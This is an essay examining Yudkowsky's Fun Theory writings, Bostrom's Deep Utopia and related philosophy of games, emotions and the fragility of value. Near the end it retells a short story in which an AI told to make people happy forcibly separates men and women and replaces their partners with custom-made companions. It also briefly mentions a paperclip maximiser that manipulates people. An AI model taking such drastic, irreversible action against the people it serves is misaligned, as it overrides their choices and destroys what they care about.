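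Yudkowsky cares whether a remembered mountain climb really took place. One commenter objected that memories are physically present in the brain, so a snapshot of the final state already includes the journey. But a false memory of the climb would produce the same snapshot. Yudkowsky's concern for what really happens is also why he wants a runner to have real rivals, a real chance of losing, and only her own strength to rely on. He admits that she didn't design her leg muscles, and says a race between robot cars would be a purer contest between their designers. Several commenters replied that nobody designs their own brain either. It seems enough that the result depends on what the runner does, wherever her talents came from.

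### Bows, baskets and World of Warcraft

A summary of *Living By Your Own Strength* contrasts hunter-gatherers, who strung their own bows and wove their own baskets, with modern people, who depend on tools they couldn't make and don't understand. Yudkowsky accepts that present civilisation needs specialists, but thinks a much richer one could let people take skills back. One commenter would rather buy good tools from an expert and get on with life. Another pointed out that our ancestors divided their labour too. Both are right, and the condition is more plausible if it requires only that people keep gaining abilities of their own, even if they still use tools made by others.

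Yudkowsky also wants actions to have lasting consequences. He writes in *31 Laws of Fun* that one great video game after another doesn't make a life story. A commenter replied that players can compete or cooperate in virtual worlds and carry lessons from one to the next, so a life spent in games needn't be a series of disconnected episodes.

Players' comments on *High Challenge* suggest a different weakness, which is that designed challenges may leave less room for ingenuity than natural ones. One player had spent just over 1,000 hours on World of Warcraft in three years, and liked its clear goals and steady rewards. But another enjoyed a similar game for only about a year, until he realised that an extraordinarily efficient way of doing something is called an invention in the real world and cheating in a game. Developers rewrite the rules to block clever solutions, whereas the laws of nature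 stay the same.

### Help that leaves room for effort

According to *Free to Optimize*, a powerful helper can harm a person in two ways. It may help so thoroughly that her own choices no longer affect the outcome, or so reliably that she stops trying, as some children with enormous trust funds do.

Yudkowsky illustrates the loss of influence with an AI that predicts that someone will earn $999,750. It wants her to have at least a million dollars, so it gives her $250. On one view, she made 99.975% of the money herself. On another, she made no difference at all, because if she had been going to slack off, the AI would have foreseen it and given her the full million. A commenter suggested looking at what the helper would have done if she had worked more or less hard, which makes the puzzle much easier:

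| The helper's policy | If she works | If she doesn't | Difference her work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $250 whatever she does | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |
| Top her up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Give $1,000,000 whatever she does | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

If she works, she gets the same $250 under the first two policies. The flat gift of a million dollars is far more generous than either, yet every dollar she earns still adds a dollar to what she has. However, someone with a million dollars may not feel like working.

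Yudkowsky would prefer to help people by giving their world better rules that are stable, the same for everybody, and simple enough to plan around. He got the idea from legal precedent, which makes the law predictable even when a later judge might know better. People know that gravity has no exceptions, so instead of praying for one, they learn how gravity works and design aeroplanes accordingly.

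One commenter noticed that the rules people would want are much less simple than gravity. Yudkowsky would like mistakes to have proportionate penalties, so that touching a hot stove might leave a blister but glancing away for two seconds wouldn't put anyone in a wheelchair for life. It's hard to see how a law of physics could single out momentary lapses, so something intelligent would probably have to apply the rule. Somebody replied that people can predict judges, whose reasoning is also complicated, because they can reason in a similar way. That would let people predict a helper that thinks roughly as humans do, but not one whose thinking is far beyond theirs.

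### Greater minds and billions of rivals

The Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, is Yudkowsky's main example of people living among far greater minds. Its citizens are healthy and beautiful, have glands that release drugs on command, and generally live about four hundred years before choosing to die. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the society and help people with whatever they want.

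In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books. Four children supposedly help to defeat the White Witch, but Aslan does the real work, and the story would make more sense without him. The Culture justifies its easy life by helping less advanced civilisations, but the Minds could do this better without humans. Yudkowsky thinks that inventing small roles for people who want to feel useful won't give them a purpose. He would either keep superintelligences out of human affairs or change people's emotions so that being unnecessary doesn't bother them. He would also let people gradually grow into Minds themselves.

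That last proposal could bring the problem back. One commenter observed that among six billion people, somebody will want to become a Mind immediately and will then overshadow the rest. It would be morally odd to hold that person back because others aren't ready for anyone so clever. Another commenter thought the Culture needs its Minds to stop ambitious humans from seizing power.

Chess is a partial test of Yudkowsky's worry. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and people still play, enter tournaments and admire the best human players. This supports his idea of keeping stronger minds off the playing field, since human players don't compete with the machines. The example is less reassuring about work that people do for others, because a surgeon whose patients would be safer with a machine can't ask them to accept a worse operation so that she can feel needed.

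Other humans can overshadow people too. In *Dunbar's Function*, Yudkowsky discusses the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate that human groups naturally contain about 150 people. Dunbar compared brain and group sizes across 36 genera of primates, found a relationship that explained 76% of the variation in group size, and extended it to humans. Yudkowsky considers the exact figure more or less bogus, and says hunter-gatherer bands typically have 30–50 people. Somebody in a band that small could easily be the best at something. If six billion people were divided among 100,000 specialisms, each specialism would still have an average of 60,000 people competing in it.

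People could invent more specialisms, such as playing tennis with a football, but Yudkowsky finds these artificial. He calls a specialism natural if it would arise even without many competitors, because nobody could master the whole field. Newton could specialise in physics, whereas a modern physicist has to pick a part of it. Yudkowsky hopes that knowledge will open up natural specialisms faster than the population grows, and that the number of people a mind can keep track of will also grow faster than the population. A commenter asked how specialising fits with living by one's own strength, and the two do seem to conflict.

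Another commenter doubted that successful neighbours do much harm, noting that people migrate to rich countries. Someone replied that immigrants he knew had been despondent for a while because their social position fell even though their incomes rose. These observations are compatible, since people may dislike losing status and still think the move worthwhile.

### When another option makes things worse

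The psychologist Barry Schwartz (2004) argued in Scientific American that abundant choice often makes people miserable. His book *The Paradox of Choice* also challenges the assumption that extra choices are harmless because people can ignore any they don't want.

In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky suggests that this happens because losses hurt people 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please them. Someone who picks one dessert from a menu of fourteen passes up thirteen others. But if each dessert were worth 10 units of pleasure and each one passed up counted as a full loss at double weight, the diner would gain 10 units and lose 260. Choosing a dessert doesn't make anyone that unhappy, so loss aversion can explain at most a much milder regret.

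The evidence for choice overload is also weaker than it first looked. In the best-known experiment, by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000), about 30% of shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams bought some, compared with 3% at a display of 24. When Benjamin Scheibehenne and two colleagues combined the available experiments ten years later, the average effect of adding options was close to zero. More choice may still harm people who don't know what they want or can't easily compare the options. Yudkowsky recalls an experiment in which people who turned down a cookie did worse on later mental tests. Martin Hagger and colleagues (2016) looked for the same kind of exhaustion in 23 laboratories, using a different task, and found almost none.

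Yudkowsky's better example, which doesn't depend on these studies, is a game in which an always-visible side corridor takes the player past every enemy and supplies all the rewards. Even a player who never used it might enjoy the game less, knowing that each fight was optional. Commenters recognised the feeling. One plays Skyrim on a hard setting and finds it more satisfying, but is tempted to lower the difficulty after every bad battle. Another complained that the ventilation shafts in Deus Ex: Human Revolution bypass nearly every obstacle. Still, the Skyrim player keeps playing on the hard setting, so being able to lower the difficulty spoils only some of his fun.

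### Who decides which options to lock away?

In reply to *Harmful Options*, Robin Hanson asked whom people would trust to remove their choices. Econlib (2004) similarly asked Schwartz which choices he would eliminate to make people happier. Agreeing on which cereals supermarkets should drop is much harder than agreeing that they stock too many.

The stakes are much higher in John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, which Yudkowsky discusses in *Devil’s Offers*. Machine intelligences will alter anyone's mind on request, and nobody may stop an adult from ruining himself. Very long lives make this especially dangerous. A person with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of giving in to a disastrous temptation would have about a 63% chance of giving in at least once over a thousand years.

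Yudkowsky suggests leaving dangerous options available but making people reach them through their own work. Someone who wanted to stimulate his own pleasure centres would first have to learn the neuroscience, and by then he might know better. For the most dangerous changes, he might have to make the discoveries himself, and Yudkowsky considers banning standardised textbooks in some fields. Hanson replied that being able to recreate a power from scratch is not a very strong sign that someone will use it well. A commenter added that it's easier to learn how to make a change than how to correct it when it goes wrong.

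Wright's novel contains a more promising idea, which Yudkowsky's essay leaves out. Under a "Werewolf Contract", a person appoints someone who may use force to keep him away from addictions and harmful alterations to his mind. One sensible decision can then protect him through many weak moments. Cancelling the contract would need a waiting period, or he could undo the protection in one weak moment. Somebody else proposed copying Windows XP, which restores the old screen settings after a few seconds unless the user confirms the new ones, in case he can no longer see the screen. But a person who had just become blissful would confirm the change. It would be safer for every trial of an alteration to end automatically, so that he decided whether to keep it in his original state of mind.

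Locks that people put on themselves are compatible with self-direction because they carry out the person's own plan. Locks that someone else imposes are harder to justify. Yudkowsky distinguishes between forbidding a power that people have developed for themselves and not giving them one they haven't developed. The distinction makes sense when there are many suppliers, but if one superintelligence controlled everything on offer, its refusal to supply something could have nearly the same effect as a ban.

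Yudkowsky is willing to accept that a benevolent superintelligence might withhold some choices, and notes that people don't call gravity a tyrant for keeping them on the ground. But nobody decided that gravity should do that, and when somebody does decide on a restriction, the people affected can reasonably ask for reasons and for a way to change it. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that he discusses particular cases partly to counter the impression that he wants to create a "God to rule us all", and that wanting such a god would be asking too little of the future. Hanson replied that the essay strengthened the impression. Yudkowsky's principle of stable, general rules gives a partial answer, because people can at least plan around a published rule. It doesn't establish who should write the rules, or what to do about an adult who is too impulsive to sign a contract and can get past any locks.

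### Bostrom's two kinds of redundancy

Astral Codex Ten points out that most utopias still have problems but handle them better. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what people would do if the problems were gone.

Bostrom uses "shallow redundancy" for a world in which nobody needs to work for a living. Some economists would doubt that this is possible, because two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Commenters on *Amputation of Destiny* debated this point about the Minds. In one commenter's example, a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets a year, and a human can make one of either. Together they could make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. But if the resources that support the human could support a second Mind, the two Minds could make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. Human labour can therefore be useful even when the resources that support it would produce more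 if they supported a Mind.

Bostrom, as quoted in Kirkus Reviews, says the end of paid work would "cause one source of purpose to dry up". He considers this a relatively superficial problem. People have lived without paid jobs before, and a society could teach its members to use leisure well.

Under "deep redundancy", people would not need to do anything as a means to something else. Bostrom illustrates this with ordinary activities. A machine that knew someone's tastes could shop for her better than she could. Tiny robots could keep her fit without exercise, and she could acquire knowledge without studying. Machines might even look after children better than people could, though Bostrom is more hesitant about this because a child's relationship with a parent may matter for its own sake.

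The writer Calum Chace finds the premise implausible, because solving problems has always revealed new ones. He prefers Kevin Kelly's "protopia", in which life is very good and gets a little better every day. He may be right that problems never run out, but new ones wouldn't give people anything necessary to do if machines could solve those better too.

Bostrom suggests several things that could still make such a life good. Two of them, pleasure and the quality of experience, don't require accomplishing anything. People could also adopt artificial purposes or pursue activities for their own sake, which he calls autotelic activity. Their ties to other people and to a culture could also give them reasons to act.

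An artificial purpose can include a condition about how someone achieves it. If a woman's goal is to climb a hill on her own legs, a machine that carried her up wouldn't help. Other people can set similar conditions. If her friend wants a song that she wrote herself, no machine can provide one, however good its songs are. She may also want to keep a promise to someone who has died, or take part in a tradition that calls for human participants. These reasons seem stronger than goals she invents alone, because they come from something she already cares about. Her friend's request would be a much weaker reason if it were made only to keep her busy.

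Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* collects reviews of the book, and one reviewer complains that Bostrom surveys all the possible answers and avoids specific predictions. In a 2024 review on his blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey also finds Bostrom cautious about endorsing particular features of a utopia. A survey is still useful to fun theory, which in its modest form needs only one answer that works.

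### Suits and Nguyen on games

The philosopher Bernard Suits reached a more definite conclusion in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue whose hero is the idle insect from Aesop's fable. He defines playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. In the full definition a game has four parts:

- a goal that someone could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole
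- the means that the rules allow, such as hitting the ball with a club
- rules that forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole by hand
- an attitude, in which the player accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible.

Suits then imagines a utopia where machines provide all goods, nobody has unmet emotional needs, and scientists have already discovered everything. He argues that people there would have no reason to do anything as a means to something else, so they would be left with games. They might still build houses or investigate nature, but someone who builds a house by hand when he could have one just by asking has chosen an unnecessary obstacle, so he is playing a game.

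Suits gives a good account of why people might choose difficulty, but he makes games cover too much. A conversation with a friend or a walk by the sea needn't involve any obstacle, and neither is a means to something else. His Grasshopper also worries that many people would think their lives worthless if they learned they were only playing games. Thomas Hurka argues in *Games and the Good* (2006) that it is good to achieve something difficult even if the goal has no value of its own, though an equally difficult achievement with a valuable goal is better. If so, people in Suits's utopia would still have worthwhile achievements, but they would miss out on some of the best kinds.

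The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains how someone can try hard to reach a goal that she doesn't really care about. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), he contrasts achievement players, who want to win, with striving players, who try to win because they want the struggle. An achievement player who finds a guide to beating her husband at their favourite board game has every reason to read it, but a striving player may choose not to, because easy wins would spoil their evenings. She still has to try to win during the game, just as Twister is funny only if the players are really trying not to fall over.

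### Proving a theorem when the answer is available

Nguyen's account helps answer the objection that self-imposed challenges are fake. Suppose a woman notices that 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, and wonders whether the first n odd numbers always add up to n². She could look up a proof in seconds, but she decides to find one herself.

After some failed attempts she draws a square of n × n dots. To enlarge it by one row and one column, she needs n dots along one side, n along the other and one in the corner. So

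(n + 1)² = n² + (2n + 1),

and 2n + 1 is exactly the next odd number. The pattern holds for one dot, and each step preserves it, so it always holds.

Her refusal to look up the answer was the only artificial part of the difficulty. She didn't know the proof, she could have failed to find it, and nobody had arranged for her to succeed. Her reasoning also establishes the result as well as a textbook would, whereas the experience machine would give her the feeling of discovery without any reasoning of her own.

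How much she loses because a proof is already available depends on what she wanted. If she only wanted to know whether the pattern holds, she wasted her time. If she wanted to be the first to prove it, she is many centuries too late. But if she wanted to understand it, merely being told it was true would not have satisfied her. Mathematicians were similarly unsatisfied in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. William Thurston later wrote, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), that the controversy came from people's desire to understand why the theorem was true and had little to do with doubts about it.

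Bostrom's world makes the case harder, because a machine could give her the understanding along with the proof. Her only remaining reason to work it out herself would be that she wants to. Someone replying to Udell in *David Udell's Shortform* argues that people find knowledge less worthwhile when it arrives instantly than when they acquire it slowly, and thinks they value the slow way for more than the pride of accomplishment. The commenter concludes that human values are to some extent masochistic. That word seems wrong for most puzzle-solvers, who enjoy much of the effort and would happily do without the headaches.

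She would also need to be able to ignore the shortcut. The striving player with the unread guide can do this, as can people who do crosswords with the answers printed at the back. Yudkowsky's worry about the visible corridor suggests that others would find it harder and might prefer a club whose members agree not to look anything up.

If engineers needed the theorem to make a bridge safe, she would have to hand over the known proof at once, just as the cancer researcher has to accept the alien's cure. She can do the mathematics for its own sake only because nobody else depends on the answer, which also means she can't get the satisfaction of having done something other people needed.

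## Changing or removing human emotions

The wish to be useful evolved in a world where other people were often in serious trouble. So did courage, grief, jealousy and much of what people feel when they love somebody. A safe world would offer few occasions for these emotions, so its inhabitants would have to leave them unused, find new objects for them or remove them.

### Reattaching a drive

Yudkowsky modeled his 2002 plan to attach existing drives to new problems on the drive to eat, which rewards smelling, chewing and swallowing along the way. He proposed that a redesigned drive should likewise reward solving the parts of a problem, and the parts of those parts, as well as reaching the final solution. When a person can tell how close she is to finishing a part, her tension and anticipation should rise as she gets nearer.

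Suppose a problem takes someone 1,000 hours to solve and divides into ten parts with ten steps each. If only the solution brings a reward, she gets one. If finishing each step and each part also brings a reward, she gets 111, or about one every nine hours.

One of Yudkowsky's commenters seems to live on the first schedule. This person has no holidays and almost no social life, works on problems that may take decades, and finds the process mostly tedious. The reward is the grin of marking a problem solved for good. The commenter still considers this one of the best lives anybody has lived, so the layered design may not suit everyone.

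Frequent rewards tempt people to repeat whichever step is easiest. Yudkowsky therefore requires the rewarded steps to come from a range so large that nearly every one is new. He rejects attaching the pleasures of sex to the Rubik's Cube, which is probably less complex than sex and has only one player. He would rather extend the social emotions into increasingly complex games with many players.

Drives that someone designed for herself would still be arbitrary, and Yudkowsky doesn't know whether anyone can solve that problem. Nobody had to choose the taste for fat, but she would need a reason to pick one drive over another, and she could only get that reason from what she already cares about.

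### Love without danger

Love is Yudkowsky's hardest case. In a safe enough world, a woman will never save her husband's life, because he will never be in danger. Plenty of people never rescue their spouses and don't feel deprived. But she may also find that she can't do anything for him that he couldn't do for himself.

Yudkowsky thinks a wife can help her husband in a way that matters only if he badly wants something he can't get alone. His example is conquering a kingdom in the online game EverQuest. Her help matters most if failing would make her husband unhappy. People could therefore either keep a limited amount of what Yudkowsky calls managed unhappiness, or adjust their emotions so that giving someone a large benefit feels as satisfying as saving them from a disaster.

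He prefers a more intricate version of the first option, in which the husband is unhappy about the kingdom only if software predicts that he will conquer it one day. Oddly, if the husband knows about the arrangement, he can infer from his misery that he will succeed, which should cheer him up.

The second option looks simpler, and Yudkowsky doesn't object to similar edits. For instance, unhappiness might stop feeling real to people who could switch it off, and he would be willing to remove the feeling that only unavoidable unhappiness is real. But he thinks it may cross into self-delusion if someone replays episodes of *The X-Files* as Scully, knowing that Mulder is a puppet, with their emotions rearranged so that they are still desperate to save him. He would accept altruism becoming rare, provided everyone got at least one chance at it, and he wouldn't miss the fear of snakes.

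### Starting with the life

In 2002, Yudkowsky started with a drive and looked for something to attach it to. By January 2009 he had reversed the order, starting with a life and asking which events in it deserved strong feelings.

People feel most strongly about events that affected their ancestors' reproduction, such as falling in love or seeing a tiger chase their child. They want no tiger attacks, but without the attacks, nothing would trigger the feelings that went with them. Yudkowsky would happily lose some emotions, including racial prejudice. But he expects that if people keep losing emotions without replacing them, their lives will become simpler and less involving, so he concludes that our descendants will need new ones.

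He thinks people should first work out the major events of a much longer life, then attach new emotions to them in proportion to their long-term effects. He doesn't want to add emotions at random, or to attach happiness to whatever happens often or comes easily, because then, he says, one might as well replace brains with pleasure centres. His main candidate for a major event is creating a child, including everything a person had to learn on the way. He thinks excitement about science is too obvious an answer, and soon stops speculating.

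This partly addresses the complaint about arbitrariness, because an event's importance is a reason to feel strongly about it. But people would still use their present emotions to judge which events were important.

Some of the new emotions might only be old ones with new objects. One commenter pointed out that people have already developed sexual fetishes for washing machines, which didn't exist when human desires evolved. Another replied that arousal is the same emotion whatever causes it, just as craving Chinese food is the same emotion as craving hamburgers. On that view, prejudice is revulsion with a bad target, and getting rid of it might only require changing the target.

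In *Higher Purpose*, Yudkowsky (2009) accepts that people with a purpose tend to report being happier, but he dislikes the advice that unhappy people should pick a cause just to cheer themselves up. He also considers whether altruists would be miserable if there were no victims left to help, and says he would sooner step in front of a train than ask for more victims to keep himself occupied. He regards an altruist's loss of purpose as a small matter compared with the grief of a mother watching her child die.

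Yudkowsky also thinks altruists would still have plenty to care about outside themselves, such as friends, family, truth and art. They would lose only the problems so urgent that it doesn't matter who solves them. One commenter had noticed that she enjoys serving other people, and that singing to them acceptably is enough to give her that enjoyment. Another suggested that clever egoists should collect "good guy points" now, because these will be the scarcest thing in utopia. Yudkowsky similarly says that anyone who wants the memory of having saved a life should do so soon.

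This is a better answer than managed unhappiness because the singer's audience doesn't have to be miserable first. So nobody needs to design a safe world that includes a set amount of distress.

### Parts that depend on one another

New emotions would still require changing the brain, and Yudkowsky thinks many enthusiasts badly underestimate how difficult that is. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so improving one may disrupt the others.

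He uses the example of Williams syndrome, which occurs when a stretch of chromosome 7 is missing. Children with the condition show little of the normal fear of strangers and often speak early and fluently, but they have trouble with shapes and simple arithmetic. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggests that the back of the brain is smaller than usual while the frontal areas are spared, so social and verbal signals dominate. Whether or not Deacon is right, one deletion affects friendliness, fear, speech and spatial reasoning together, so someone who only wanted to be more outgoing might not be able to change that trait alone.

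Antidepressants are a milder example. In a survey by Guy Goodwin and colleagues (2017), 46% of depressed patients taking them reported some emotional blunting, which can dull pleasure along with distress. Depression itself can cause blunting, so the drugs may not cause all of it.

Risks also accumulate. If each change to a mind had an independent 90% chance of leaving it sound, 20 changes would leave it sound only about 12% of the time. People could test each change and undo the bad ones, but Yudkowsky fears that some kinds of madness would take a while to show, and that a person might not notice her goals shifting gradually.

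He also mentions Bostrom's test: if a change has only advantages and a simple mutation could have produced it, why hasn't evolution made it already? In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and Anders Sandberg list some good answers. Conditions may have changed, evolution may have been unable to reach the better design, or the change may be good for people without helping them reproduce. The last answer applies to many emotions. Jealousy may have helped our ancestors leave more children while making them miserable, so the test gives us a reason to look for side effects but very little reason to think jealousy is good for us.

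### A short phrase and a vast redesign

In *Changing Emotions* (2009), Yudkowsky uses a change of sex as an example of something far easier to say than to do. He was responding to a man who wanted a female but "otherwise identical" copy of himself. The new body alone would require new brain maps, and a martial artist would have to retrain for perhaps a year. He also holds that male and female brains differ, and that if he woke up with a female brain, he wouldn't call the resulting woman "me".

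His most general point is that changing or removing brain circuits may leave a person unable to make sense of her own past, because a memory is a pattern recorded by particular circuits. To avoid this, she might have to keep the old circuits alongside the new ones and switch between them, which no human brain has ever done.

Transgender readers disagreed about the example. One objected that Yudkowsky assumed gendered behaviour was hard-wired, and said that gender identity works like other social identities, such as religion. Yudkowsky replied that experiments have established some sex differences in the brain, and that a transgender reader of an earlier draft had more or less agreed with him. Another reader, a few years into transition, agreed that minds are hard to change and said they had needed to relearn how to run. A third said that many small changes after starting hormones, beginning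 with how everything smelled, had together made them almost a different person.

The second reader's experience bears on the claim about memory. This person could no longer remember what their earlier body had felt like, and some old memories had lost that detail but were otherwise intact. Another commenter remembers being disgusted by things that no longer disgust them, and doubts that anyone needs a second set of circuits to cope with that. These changes are much smaller than rebuilding a brain, but they suggest that people can still remember the facts of an experience after losing the feeling that went with it.

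One reader proposed trying new emotions in trials that end automatically, after anything from an hour to a hundred years. Once the trial ends, the person may remember that she enjoyed the new emotion but not what was enjoyable about it, which could bias her against the change. If she decided while still changed, she would be biased towards it. The best evidence for the change would be that she wanted it both during the trial and afterwards.

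### Surroundings first

Because of these dangers, Yudkowsky would change people's surroundings before their minds, and he prefers small changes to large ones. A person who dislikes her new surroundings can still say so, whereas someone who has changed her emotions in the wrong way may no longer want to change them back.

The reader who proposed timed trials also thought that leaving emotions alone wasn't safe. People have already transformed their environment while keeping the emotions of hunter-gatherers, and it hasn't gone especially well. Adolescence and falling in love also change people without any deliberate modification. This is a good argument against putting off emotional changes forever, but it is compatible with changing people's surroundings first.

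Yudkowsky says we can't keep exactly our present emotions forever, and asks whether anybody would still want to want chocolate-chip cookies when the last sun grows cold. In 2024 a reader replied that they absolutely would.

### Made-to-order partners

Changing one person's emotions also affects the people close to them. In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky uses "empathy" for predicting another mind by making one's own brain imitate it, and "sympathy" for sharing what the other person feels. Psychologists often call these cognitive and affective empathy. Vampire bats have a specific habit of sharing blood with their allies, whereas a human who winces when a friend winces has a reason to help with nearly anything that could go wrong.

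An agent can predict people without sympathising with them. A paperclip maximiser could predict people very accurately and smile at the right moments, but it would regard them as machines to manipulate. Yudkowsky relates sympathy to mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it watches the same action. Neuroscientists now make more modest claims about these cells, but the distinction between prediction and sympathy doesn't depend on them.

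If someone removed her own capacity for sadness, she could still work out that her friend was grieving and bring him dinner. But she couldn't be sad with him, and he might mind. So an edit that seems private may take something from people who never agreed to it.

*Interpersonal Entanglement* concerns a more complete withdrawal from other people. A friend told Yudkowsky that he wanted to spend a million years having sex with catgirls, meaning made-to-order partners with no consciousness. Yudkowsky told the friend he would get bored, and the friend said he would modify his own brain to prevent that. Two years later, the friend had changed his mind.

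Yudkowsky objects, as in the 31 laws, that people would lose the complexity of dealing with another mind, and romance would become a single-player game. He would rather give both sexes a few psychological nudges, and is willing to bet that these could remove 90% of the needless frustration in relationships for large parts of the population. He has no evidence for the 90%, and "a few psychological nudges" is the kind of short phrase he warned about.

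A commenter replied that a chess program isn't conscious but can still be a demanding opponent, so a designed partner could be as difficult as anyone liked. This answers the complaint about simplicity but not the one about sympathy, because there would be nobody whose happiness the human could share. The lack of sympathy seems to be the better objection to catgirls. Another reader asked whether catgirls would be worse than involuntary celibacy, and someone else suggested an AI matchmaker, which would at least avoid altering anyone's mind. Yudkowsky concedes that he can't show why his wish for humanity to stay together should bind people who don't share it.

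He also wrote a short story in which the partners are conscious. A programmer has told an AI to make people happy, with 107 precautions, including that it must never want to tamper with their minds. The AI calculates that men and women can't make each other as happy as custom-made companions could. It moves all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and creates ideal companions for both. Stephen Grass wakes up in a body that won't age and meets a beautiful woman who is five minutes old and appalled by what has happened. He has lost his wife and daughter. The AI expects humanity to be considerably happier in about a week. It will shut itself down once 90% of people have asked it to die, and when Stephen asks, the figure is 89.8%.

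The AI fully follows Yudkowsky's rule about minds but takes away what Stephen cares about most. Changing people's surroundings is safer than changing their minds only if the changes are modest and people can refuse them. The story also gives a reason not to measure relationships by their complexity, since the new woman may be as complicated as Stephen's wife. One commenter thought the arrangement wasn't so bad, because rebuilding technology and reuniting the species would give everybody a noble purpose. But that purpose depends on the men still wanting the families they lost.

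### How much pain to keep

Pearce would replace pain entirely with gradients of well-being. In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky considers this plan by comparing life with fiction. He learned from writing manuals that a story needs conflict, or more bluntly that every scene must end in disaster, and he finds stories in which everything goes right almost unbearable to read. But the best story doesn't describe the best life, since few people find their lives emptier because nobody has tried to kill them recently.

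He suspects that great stories tend to be tragedies because intense pain is so much easier to produce than intense pleasure. A novice can cause agony with one kick, while even an expert might need hours to produce an equally strong pleasure. If people could feel joys as intense and varied as their pains, tragedy might lose its advantage.

Yudkowsky guesses that abolishing pain wouldn't have to make a speck of dust in the eye feel like torture. Some people are born unable to feel pain, and he has never heard that they find a shortage of pleasure intolerable. But they can still be sad, so they are evidence only about bodily pain. Abdella Habib and colleagues (2019) described a closer case, a Scottish woman in her sixties who had felt hardly any pain all her life and got the lowest possible scores on questionnaires about anxiety and depression. She often burned herself without noticing and was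 forgetful, but she had brought up children and worked as a teacher. She is only one person, and she still lived among people who could suffer.

Yudkowsky is drawn to an alternative he calls the path of courage. It would keep the pain that warns people away from a fire, and perhaps the pain of losing a lover, but remove pain that grinds a mind down. It would also make people harder to damage, so that there might be "broken legs, or even broken hearts, but no broken people."

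Yudkowsky sees that this may not be a stable stopping point. A child who grew up in such a world, and knew cancer only from history, might find heartbreak as pointless as we find cancer and want to abolish it too. Each generation could repeat the argument about whatever pain was left, so the path of courage may be a slow route to Pearce's world. Yudkowsky wonders whether he prefers the path of courage only because it is the smaller change, and says he doesn't know.

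Eliezer Yudkowsky put the dispute into a longer story, *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), in which a human ship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own conscious children and consider this central to morality. The Super Happy People have abolished their own suffering and can't bear anyone else's. The Super Happy People propose a compromise in which all three species change. Humans would no longer feel bodily pain, embarrassment or romantic misery, but they would start eating their own offspring before the offspring became conscious.

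The humans are horrified that the Babyeaters let children suffer for the sake of a tradition. The Super Happy People feel the same way about humans, who could also spare their children pain but don't. In one ending, humanity submits. In the other, the humans destroy a star to cut off the aliens' route, killing billions of people. The Super Happy People's enormous sympathy makes them unwilling to accept a refusal, so sympathy without respect for other people's choices can be dangerous too.

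### Is value fragile?

Yudkowsky's caution about deleting emotions reflects a larger claim, which he published on 29 January 2009, a few days after finishing the fun theory series. According to a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile*, the builders of an AI could omit just one thing that humans value and end up with a dull or empty future. A mind without boredom might replay one experience forever. Machines might also make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't certain that this is possible.

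The claim goes beyond saying that human values are complex. LessWrong's entry on *complexity of value* quotes philosopher William Frankena's long list of things people seem to want for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, self-expression, adventure and a good reputation. The list is good evidence that value has many components, but it doesn't show that losing one would ruin the rest, since a world without adventure might still be pleasant to live in.

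Whether it would be ruinous depends on how the components combine. Suppose there are ten, each scored from 0 to 1, and the value of a future is either their average or their product.

| | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All ten complete | 1 | 1 |
| One at half strength | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| One missing | 0.9 | 0 |
| All ten at 90% | 0.9 | 0.35 |

Consciousness seems to multiply the other components of value, because without it nobody would enjoy the beauty or the friendships. Reputation seems more like one item in an average, so losing it would lower the total without destroying it. Yudkowsky says only that *more than one* possible loss would be ruinous, which doesn't require every component to be a multiplier. As a point of logic, he is right that a future with nearly all the components could still have hardly any value.

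How likely this is to happen is an empirical question that depends on what the people or machines shaping the future want. Suppose a planner divides 100 units of resources between two goods, and we value the result as the product of the two amounts. The best division is 50 and 50, which is worth 2,500. A planner who has never heard of the second good gives it nothing, so the result is worth nothing to us. Another planner wants both goods but gives the first 1.5 times as much weight as the second. If she values each good logarithmically, so that extra amounts matter less and less, she will choose 60 and 40, which is worth 2,400, or 96% of the best result. If each extra unit of a good matters as much to her as the last, the same weights lead her to put all 100 units into the first good, and the result is again worth nothing to us.

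A missing value is therefore much more dangerous than a slightly misjudged one, unless the planner never has enough of anything. This helps with an awkward consequence of Yudkowsky's view. Most people wouldn't expect a future designed to fit a neighbour's values perfectly to be nearly worthless, but it should be if every small difference in values ruined the outcome. Neighbours generally care about the same things in different proportions, and they usually want some of each.

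Other critics doubt that the important components would be missing. A mathematician on LessWrong replied that fruit flies and coast guards use the same search pattern because it is efficient, so boredom may be less peculiar to humans than Yudkowsky thinks. Another commenter argued that anything that evolves must be destructible, and will therefore come to value protecting itself. These arguments give some reason to expect human values to overlap with those of evolved aliens. They are weaker for designed minds, and a mind could use an efficient search pattern without enjoying what it finds.

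*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, defends a related view that doesn't depend on an AI with badly chosen goals. They argue that a future of abundance and freedom with little suffering, which most people would happily call a utopia, could still miss most of its potential value because of a single moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds. They also suggest that value may be a product of many factors, in which case most futures fall far below the best one. Some ethical theories are easier to satisfy, for instance because they set a low limit on how good a future can be, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think the more plausible theories are hard to satisfy.

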